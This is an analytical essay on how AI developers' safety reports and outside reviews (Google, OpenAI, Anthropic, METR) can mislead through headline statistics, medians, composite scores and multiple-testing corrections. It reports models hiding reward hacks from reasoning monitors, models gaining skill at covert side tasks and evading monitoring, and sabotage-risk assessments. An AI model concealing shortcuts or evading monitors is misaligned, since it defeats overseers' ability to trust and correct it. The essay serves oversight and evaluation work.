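In October 2026, Google published figures from a training run that show how a true number can make a bad headline. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes the run, in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written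 reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report. During the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent. But features of the model's solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If Google had reported only the drop in hacking-related words, readers would have concluded that the penalty worked.

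Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, and the 26% increase is the true increase in shortcuts. It would have mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end, it would have taken 126, mentioned 80 and left out 46. The shortcuts it left out would have roughly quadrupled, while those it mentioned would have fallen by only about a tenth. This is a rough estimate because the features only suggest hacking, but the 61% drop in certain words does not mean that shortcuts fell by 61%.

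The rise from 11.2% to 36.4% would not have been enough by itself either, because these figures are shares and could have risen even if the model had taken fewer shortcuts overall. Readers also need the change in the total.

Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run from after Google hid the model's thoughts, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so its figures do not show how often Argon takes shortcuts. A fair headline would have been "Penalising the model's reasoning led it to hide more of its shortcuts, and it probably took more of them".

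A similar problem arises with GPT-6 Astra, a model in wide use. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than its predecessor, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a large simulation. Two points later, the overview reports that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. The model has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

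Both findings may be correct, but the loss of monitorability limits how much anyone can trust the improvement in alignment. Suppose the old and new models each misbehave seriously 1,000 times, and a monitor that reads their reasoning catches 80% of the old model's misbehaviour but only 40% of the new model's. The new model would get half as many flags without behaving any better. OpenAI does not explain in the overview how its simulation produced the flags. This objection would be much weaker if the monitor mainly checked what the model did, such as which files it deleted.

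OpenAI points out that its worrying findings come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall. This is a reasonable defence, since a model that can hide misbehaviour when told to may never do so otherwise. But if the lower overall rate was measured with the same kind of monitoring, it cannot fully rule out hidden misbehaviour. Records of Astra's actions would be more convincing than anything it wrote about them.

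OpenAI was right to give the bad news its own place in a list of only seven points, but it would have done better to put both findings in one sentence, because people will quote the claim about alignment by itself. Anthropic disclosed something similar in its September summary. Mythos 5.1 was among the best models Anthropic had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning and at finishing covert side tasks undetected, which Anthropic took as "weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor". This comes at the end of a long account of the model's behaviour, even though it affects how much readers can rely on the rest of that account.

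### What a median hides

Two of Anthropic's chemistry experts in effect gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 out of 4, and the third gave it a 0. The median is 3, and the mean is 2, a rating none of them gave. A reader who saw only the median would think the experts had found the model's advice as good as a specialist's, and would not learn that one had found it useless.

Anthropic avoided both mistakes by describing the split in words and plotting each rating as a separate dot. The only median it gave was 2, for biology. That median alone could hide top ratings of 4, since ratings of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 4 have the same median as five ratings of 2. Readers can rule this out because Anthropic also reported that no expert gave a 4, which matters much more to the CB-2 verdict than the median does.

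The chemists may have disagreed because one of them marks harshly, because some were better at getting useful answers from the model, or because they asked about different things. If one of them marked harshly, averaging the ratings would be fairly harmless. But if the model is good at one kind of chemical problem and very bad at another, an average describes its ability at neither, and an attacker would choose the problem it is good at. Three ratings are too few to show which explanation is right. Anthropic could find out more by having every expert mark the same few conversations as well as their own.

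Anthropic did separate two other judgements by asking the experts to rate both how much the model helped them and, from 0 to 3, how feasible the resulting attack would be. They found the scenarios largely feasible. Merging the two ratings would have credited the model with some of the experts' own skill, since a good chemist can produce a workable plan even with an unhelpful model.

### Rules for combining results

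Suppose a developer trains a new model to report honestly on its own work and sets a requirement for each of four measures beforehand. Higher scores are better on all four, and the tests are large enough that chance has little effect on the results.

| Measure | Old model | New model | Change in points | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reports about finished work | 70% | 85% | +15 | Gain of at least 10 |
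| Harmless requests answered | 95% | 95% | 0 | Loss of at most 2 |
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 96% | −3 | Loss of at most 2 |
| Planted sabotage caught by the monitor | 90% | 78% | −12 | Loss of at most 2 |

The developer could name one primary outcome, as most clinical trials do. If it chose honest reports, the headline would be "target met". This rule stops the developer from announcing whichever of the four measures came out best, and it works well for an experiment with a single purpose. It is too narrow for a decision about release, because the loss in monitoring would be reported as a secondary result.

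If every part must pass, as in the earlier claim about sycophancy and accuracy, a single failure makes the headline "claim not met". The developer then can't use a success to hide a failure, but a reader can't tell from the headline whether the model narrowly missed one requirement or failed them all.

The all-must-pass rule can also be lax when a "pass" means the model did something dangerous. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each of the ten pathogens in the DNA screening test would succeed on all ten, as Anthropic's lower level of concern requires, only about 35% of the time. Developers should call a model safe only if every test comes out well, but they should not wait for every test to come out badly before calling it dangerous.

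Another rule is to base the headline on the worst result. The headline would then be "the monitor now misses 22% of planted sabotage, up from 10%". The rule makes sense for catastrophic risks, because refusing every question about nerve agents doesn't make a model less dangerous in the hands of a hacker. But people may disagree about which result is worst. The fall in refusals from 99% to 96% means that the model answers four times as many harmful requests as before, even though it looks minor next to the loss in monitoring. The developer should therefore decide in advance how serious a given loss on each measure would be.

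A weighted score combines the results into one number. With equal weights, the four changes above cancel out exactly, so the headline is "no change". If honest reporting counts double, the score rises by 3 points, and if monitoring counts double, it falls by 2.4. Anyone who sets the weights after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the score rises or falls. Even with fixed weights, a composite score may be unreliable. Gringras found the reliability of one built from four safety tests too uncertain to support release decisions.

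Some scores contain weights that readers may not notice. On factual questions, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Anthropic reports a net accuracy score slightly below the older model's, with the difference inside the error bars. But the new model is worse for a pharmacist who would much rather get no answer than a wrong one.

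The developer could also print the table without an overall verdict. Anthropic did something like this for harmful and sensitive requests, calling the results "mixed" compared with Mythos 5. It explained that the new model rarely refused harmless requests, responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. This approach is honest and keeps most of the information.

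The drawback of reporting results without a single headline is that readers write their own. In Anthropic's automated audit, for example, Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic gave both comparisons, but a journalist with room for only one could truthfully report either a decline or an improvement. The company also has to make an overall judgment, even if it doesn't publish one, when it decides whether to release the model.

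A developer should probably give one verdict for each claim or danger and none for the model as a whole. If it claims an improvement, the claim should pass only if every part of what it promised holds. If it is assessing a danger, the worst valid result should decide the verdict, and the summary should name that result. The developer can then explain why it released the model despite, say, the loss in monitoring. Experts would still use their judgement, as people who favour weighing the evidence want, but readers would see what the experts had decided to accept.

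### False alarms across many tests

If the worst result determines the headline, running more tests produces more false alarms. Suppose a harmless model takes 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95^20), so a developer that followed the rule mechanically would report a danger in nearly two out of three harmless models. The figure is lower if the tests tend to go wrong together, for instance because they share questions.

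The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 20 tests then raises an alarm only if a harmless model would produce such a result at most 0.25% of the time, which brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%. This is a sensible precaution when a team is looking for good news, because if it tries a new method on 20 measures and announces the one that improved, that improvement is probably due to chance.

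When the team is looking for danger, the same correction can hide it. Suppose the model is dangerous in one of the 20 areas, and the test for that area has an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. For a typical large test that looks for a change in one direction, the correction cuts that chance to about 37%, only because the developer ran 19 other tests. With 100 tests, the chance would be about 21%, so a developer could make an alarming result disappear by adding many easy, unrelated tests. The correction also guards against false alarms, which do less harm than missed dangers.

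The developer can treat an alarm at the 5% level as a reason to test again, with four times as many questions, all new, instead of correcting. A harmless model has only a 0.25% chance of failing the same test twice by accident, so the chance of a confirmed false alarm across all 20 tests is about 5%, as with the correction. The larger test would hardly ever miss the real danger, so the chance of confirming it stays close to 80%. This adds little work, since on average only one in 20 tests of a harmless model would need repeating. A repeat won't expose a fault that both sets of questions share, so the developer still has to check that the test is valid.

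The number of alarms also matters. A harmless model would set off four or more of 20 independent tests less than 2% of the time, so four weak alarms deserve a closer look even if none would remain significant after the correction.

If the developer has to publish before the repeat is finished, it should report both the alarm and the number of tests: "One of 20 tests raised an alarm, which often happens by chance. We are repeating that test with more questions and will keep the extra safeguards until we have the result." If it wrote only "no significant results after correction", readers would not know that a test needed repeating.

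## Whether published verdicts follow from the evidence: outside reviews and corrections

A rule for combining results or repeating alarms protects readers only if somebody applies it properly, and usually the developer alone runs the tests, decides which results count and writes the verdict. People who favour weighing all the evidence think this can work if the developer explains its reasons, because outsiders can then find the mistakes. Supporters of the other three views doubt that an explanation written after the results is enough. Outsiders have now checked a number of published verdicts, and Anthropic has changed several of its own, so both sides have some evidence.

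### What three reports from 2025 left out

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the three researchers independently graded each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. All three then met to settle disagreements and sent the grades to the companies, which could object.

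The researchers also recorded the best grade that any report earned on each criterion. By this generous measure, the reports at least partly satisfied 16 of 23 criteria, 8 of them fully. Individual reports did much worse. Google's satisfied at most 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any one test, even counting partial grades, and Anthropic's at most 11 of 23.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They lacked example questions from the tests and full accounts of how the evaluators had drawn out the model's abilities. STREAM's falsification rule requires a concrete result that would have changed the report's conclusion, and none of the reports gave one. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, and OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, but neither explained how a set of results would lead to a different verdict.

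Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six tests only with those of other Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. Even so, the omission matters, because a reader who saw the experts' scores would want Google to explain why the model still fell short of the critical level.

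The study covers only three reports, which the companies wrote before STREAM existed, and all three researchers had helped to write the standard. They accept that other people might grade some criteria differently. A report could also satisfy every criterion and still reach the wrong verdict.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Anthropic's September 2026 card is consistent with this, though it too lacks a rule for combining scores. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies that want to keep using judgement could publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would point to a substantially higher risk than they expect. The companies would remain free to revise their interpretation later.

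### Results without reasons, and reasons without results

Another critic of the 2025 reports complained that companies published scores and conclusions but seldom the reasoning that connected them. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Yet o3 had matched or beaten human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported and done well on the fourth, which OpenAI thought was nearing saturation. The critic could not find out why these scores put the model just below the High threshold instead of above it.

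If OpenAI had answered that written tests are weak evidence of laboratory skill, it could not have used the same tests to show that the model was safe, and it would have had to name other evidence. The critic wanted companies to explain how they interpreted their results and what would change their minds, which would have taken them very little work.

The published scores may themselves be too low. Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a set of AI research tasks and 0.21 for the older Sonnet 3.6, but an outside evaluator had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. Google DeepMind reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow for several attempts and got about 0.72. These cases show that a verdict can follow from a published score and still be wrong about the model. They don't show how often such errors occur,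 because the critic chose them for being striking.

A more recent analysis found the opposite problem, in which a system card included the evidence but its summary didn't reflect it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers pointed to a finding by the British government's AI institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Mythos 5 and its safeguards had also become worse at blocking prompt injection and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic disclosed all this, but in the researchers' view it did so "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

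The sevenfold ratio should be reported with the underlying rates, because a rise from 1 case in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000 would matter less than one from 5% to 35%. Still, three safety measures had worsened, and the summary should have included that. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 and considers the problem common to the industry. It also credits Anthropic with being more open than its competitors about how its models compare with others and about test questions that had leaked into the training data.

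### METR's two verdicts

All these critics worked from published documents. But Anthropic has repeatedly given unpublished evidence to METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. In its most detailed reviews, METR grades each of Anthropic's main claims on whether Anthropic presented enough information, whether Anthropic's reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim.

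| METR's review | On Anthropic's conclusion | On Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agrees that the risk is very low | Mostly adequate, but perhaps overconfident about what monitoring would catch |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low but not negligible | Several supporting claims are weak without more analysis |
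| May 2026: automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agrees that the risk is very low | Inadequate to establish the conclusion |
| November 2026: automated research by Anthropic's July 2026 models | Agrees that catastrophic risk was low, but thinks the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold | "Roughly two" would have described the speed-up better than "less than two" |

In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published the first report in the series, a practice run titled *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They argued that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes by itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. One of their reasons was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR replied that the model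 might not need to write down a harmful aim to act on it, but considered this unlikely to lead to serious sabotage in a model of such limited ability.

Anthropic also changed its report in response to METR's review. An earlier version of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems. METR still wanted Anthropic to spell out which evidence its conclusion depended on, a complaint similar to STREAM's.

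Reviewers make slips too. METR agreed in the summary of the same review that the risk was "low", but in the body it agreed that the risk was "very low", which is a different rating in Anthropic's usage.

### The survey with a missing answer

METR's two verdicts disagreed most sharply in May 2026. Anthropic had claimed in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had saturated most tests of its ability to work alone, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

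According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the most reassuring answer available to the 16 employees Anthropic surveyed was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer and Anthropic could have reported a unanimous result, but a 40% chance would be a poor basis for calling a risk very low. The survey's title and wording also made clear that Anthropic hoped to rule the capability out.

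Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic asked them what they had meant, and then reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different one, and in effect counted the missing answer as a no. METR more accurately said that one participant had not answered directly, and that the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

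One missing answer out of 16 matters more than usual here because "none" sounds much stronger than "15 of 16", and because Anthropic followed up with people whose answers implied more risk, just as it had questioned alarming test scores more than reassuring ones. METR found no sign that the five were strongly pressured, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. It considered the follow-up itself a minor issue.

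METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which a better survey would not have closed. Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the programming, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only chose the direction.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

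Anthropic planned to correct its wording, so METR published two reviews, one of the report as received and one that assumed the corrections. METR recommended that readers use the first. This was a good choice, because otherwise correcting the sentence would have removed the fault from the record.

### Why the argument needs its own verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic but also found the evidence inadequate, and announcing only one of these would have misled readers about something they needed to know. Readers would reasonably have assumed that the survey had shown the risk to be very low if METR had announced only its agreement, and many would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was dangerous if it had announced only that the evidence was inadequate.

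People deciding whether to use Opus 4.6 mostly need the verdict on the conclusion. The verdict on the argument matters more for the next model, because a company tends to reuse its methods. By Mayo's standard, the survey was hardly a test, since it would have given the same reassuring result across a wide range of beliefs about the model. This weakness did no harm in February because other evidence supported the same conclusion. With a more capable model, the other evidence might have supported the opposite conclusion, and the survey could still have given a reassuring result.

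The outside evidence is also limited. In March, METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident about sabotage if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without one is good evidence against frequent problems but weak evidence against a rare catastrophe. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5 and has no public record because the company has not released it. Readers must therefore rely almost entirely on Anthropic's own evidence and argument, which makes a weak argument a much more serious fault.

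A reasonable argument can also lead to a false conclusion if one of its facts is wrong. A reviewer who checked only the reasoning would miss the error. Anthropic discovered such a case in 2026.

### Why published verdicts changed

A company may change a verdict because its models have changed, because it has discovered something that was already true, because it has reconsidered the same evidence, or because it chose the wrong word. All but the first of these reasons call the original verdict into question, so readers need to know the reason as well as the new rating. Anthropic changed verdicts for several of these reasons during 2026.

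In June, Anthropic corrected a rating in the Fable 5 card from "low" to "very low". The two ratings are adjacent on the company's scale, and METR had mixed them up as well, so readers can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a trivial typing error or changed its assessment unless a note gives the reason.

Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised its rating of the risk of misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), a machine-written summary, connects the report with recent cyber incidents inside the company. Those incidents were new facts, and the report also covered newer and more capable models than the February one. METR had agreed with the lower rating for Opus 4.6 in March. The change therefore looks mostly like a response to events and gives little reason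 to think the earlier verdict was wrong. Anthropic added that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", which helpfully showed that the decision was close.

The same report contains a clearer case of a flawed first verdict. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous content, that it had failed to notice for eleven months. It then retrospectively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though no higher than "low". The rating changed because the protection had been weaker than Anthropic believed when it published the earlier rating, not because the models had become more dangerous in August.

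Outsiders could not have caught that error from any explanation in a system card, because Anthropic didn't know about it either. Someone had to check whether the filters were running. Anthropic could have hidden the gap afterwards, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits it with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. But ai.rud.is describes the revised rating as "quiet", and a company that corrects a safety rating should announce the correction at least as prominently as the original.

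### Whether AI had doubled the pace of progress

Anthropic's verdict on AI research changed more gradually, and it is harder to say when it became wrong. The company has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research.
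- AI's automation of research is a plausible cause, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs.

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation. The statements below all date from 2026.

| Date | Source | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| September 1 | Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 | The risk from automated research is "not applicable" |
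| September 22 | Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 | A speed-up of at least 1.5 |
| Early November | Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR | A speed-up of about 2, and the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold already |
| November 10 | Anthropic's amended filing | The company has met the threshold, because of the progress it expects |

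METR's estimate comes mainly from two reports it published on the same day. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used the same access to assess what Anthropic had written in August.

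METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other defensible analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

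On the fixed scale of verdicts, where 1 means no change and 2 is the target, an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 gives "effect shown, target unresolved". The benchmarks support the claim that progress has sped up, but they are not enough to tell whether it has doubled, so neither "not yet" nor "already crossed" follows from them alone. METR also relied on other evidence, most of which it could not publish, and its team was still not unanimous.

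The choice of baseline adds to the doubt. METR compared the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) points out that Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for part of that period, which could make the later increase look larger. The threshold uses the fastest sustained earlier rate as its baseline, so the speed-up it measures might be smaller than METR's figure.

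"Twice as fast" can also mean very different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra shows how a number that large could be consistent with overall progress only doubling. Suppose better algorithms and more computing power previously contributed equally to progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, tripling that pace takes about nine times (three squared) as much work. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times, or perhaps 10 once the easy ideas run out, and she calls the estimate very uncertain.

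Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. By Cotra's reasoning, research would have to speed up by much more than that to double the progress of the models. A verdict about "a factor of 2" needs to state whether it refers to the speed of research or the progress of the models.

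### New facts or a flawed first verdict

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the estimates rose during the autumn. Anthropic's went from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.7 in a later card for a Haiku model, and METR's reached 1.9 after METR added recent internal models. People who looked only at released models could reasonably have seen one jump and otherwise steady progress, but the internal models made a lasting change much more plausible. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so its expectations are unlikely to explain the result.

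This supports the view that new facts changed the verdict. But Anthropic's private version of the August report, which METR was allowed to read, gives reason to doubt the original wording. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was already just below a factor of 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

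Anthropic's August verdict of "not yet" was a defensible guess, but it was too confident for a published finding. Anthropic's best estimate was just below 2, and it suspected that the estimate was too high, so it probably did believe that the true figure was below 2. But the public sentence left out how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic felt about it. "Probably not yet, but we cannot rule it out" would have been accurate and would have revealed nothing useful to a competitor.

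The threshold covers what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes, so an observed speed-up below 2 cannot show by itself that the company has not met it; a forecast is also needed. If Anthropic already expected in August that its next models would pass a factor of 2, it had met the threshold then, regardless of the speed-up from its current models.

In the amended filing of November 10, Anthropic said that its conclusion rested on expected progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". This is much clearer than the August wording, because readers can see what kind of evidence supports the verdict. But the company's view of the present speed-up is still unclear. Anthropic could have given two verdicts, "observed: unresolved" and "expected: met", and published the forecast so that others could check it later.

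This sequence could somewhat reassure someone who trusts the company to weigh the evidence, since Anthropic gave METR access and then changed its verdict within three months. Supporters of precommitted falsifiers could answer that the company had a numerical threshold all along but could still delay the finding, because it had not specified the index, the baseline or how to treat a result that straddled 2. Both accounts fit the dates, but the second is more useful to a company writing its next threshold, because Anthropic could have settled all three choices in July.

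### What reviewers can see and publish

METR found the difference between Anthropic's public and private wording only because it had access to both versions. Such access is very valuable, but it depends on the developer at every stage.

Outside reviewers' access to evidence has varied greatly even within one autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20, relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and METR called the review "relatively lightweight". For the acceleration study in November, METR used benchmark scores for unreleased models, details of the computing power used in training, and interviews. Even then, Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models. METR's agreement in October was therefore weaker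 evidence than its agreement in November, although a newspaper might have reported both as "independent review".

Anthropic's control over publication has loosened. For the May review, a nondisclosure agreement let the company redact sensitive passages or stop publication, and it still had a veto over the October review. It used neither power in either case. But a veto can cause the same publication bias as a journal's preference for positive results, even if the reviewers don't soften their conclusions. METR reduced this risk in the spring by getting permission to tell people that a review was under way, so that outsiders might notice if no review appeared. For the November assessment, METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose whether important findings depended on redacted material.

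Redaction was a much bigger problem in November. In 2025, METR had compared the full and public versions of Anthropic's report and judged the removals small and justified. This time, according to METR, Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That concern is serious, since faster progress everywhere is part of the danger the threshold is supposed to address. But withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and outsiders can't judge how much each reason influenced the decision.

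METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see from the table which parts of the argument lack public evidence, but not whether the undisclosed evidence supports those parts. METR acknowledged that people had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

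The retelling also left out much of the uncertainty. The one-line summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives the pace as "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", but omits METR's restriction to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to grade. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complicated work.

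METR took no payment from Anthropic for the acceleration study, but it accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. METR says other companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, have also given it access and free use of models. A reviewer that offends a developer may lose the access it needs for the next review. METR's published criticism suggests that this risk has not stopped it from criticising developers, though outsiders cannot see which questions it decided not to pursue.

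A government institute with a legal right to the evidence would be better placed to check whether the public verdict matched the private one. The European AI Office already receives fuller reports under the Code of Practice, so it could start this comparison without the developer's permission. It would need staff who understood the evidence as well as METR's staff do. A second reviewer would help show how much the outcome depended on one team's judgement.

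Most of the faults described here are Anthropic's, partly because it has let METR examine its reasoning and publish the results. Other developers may have made similar mistakes in reports that no outsider has checked against the private evidence. Counting corrections would therefore be a poor way to rank companies by honesty, since a developer could avoid corrections by refusing every review.
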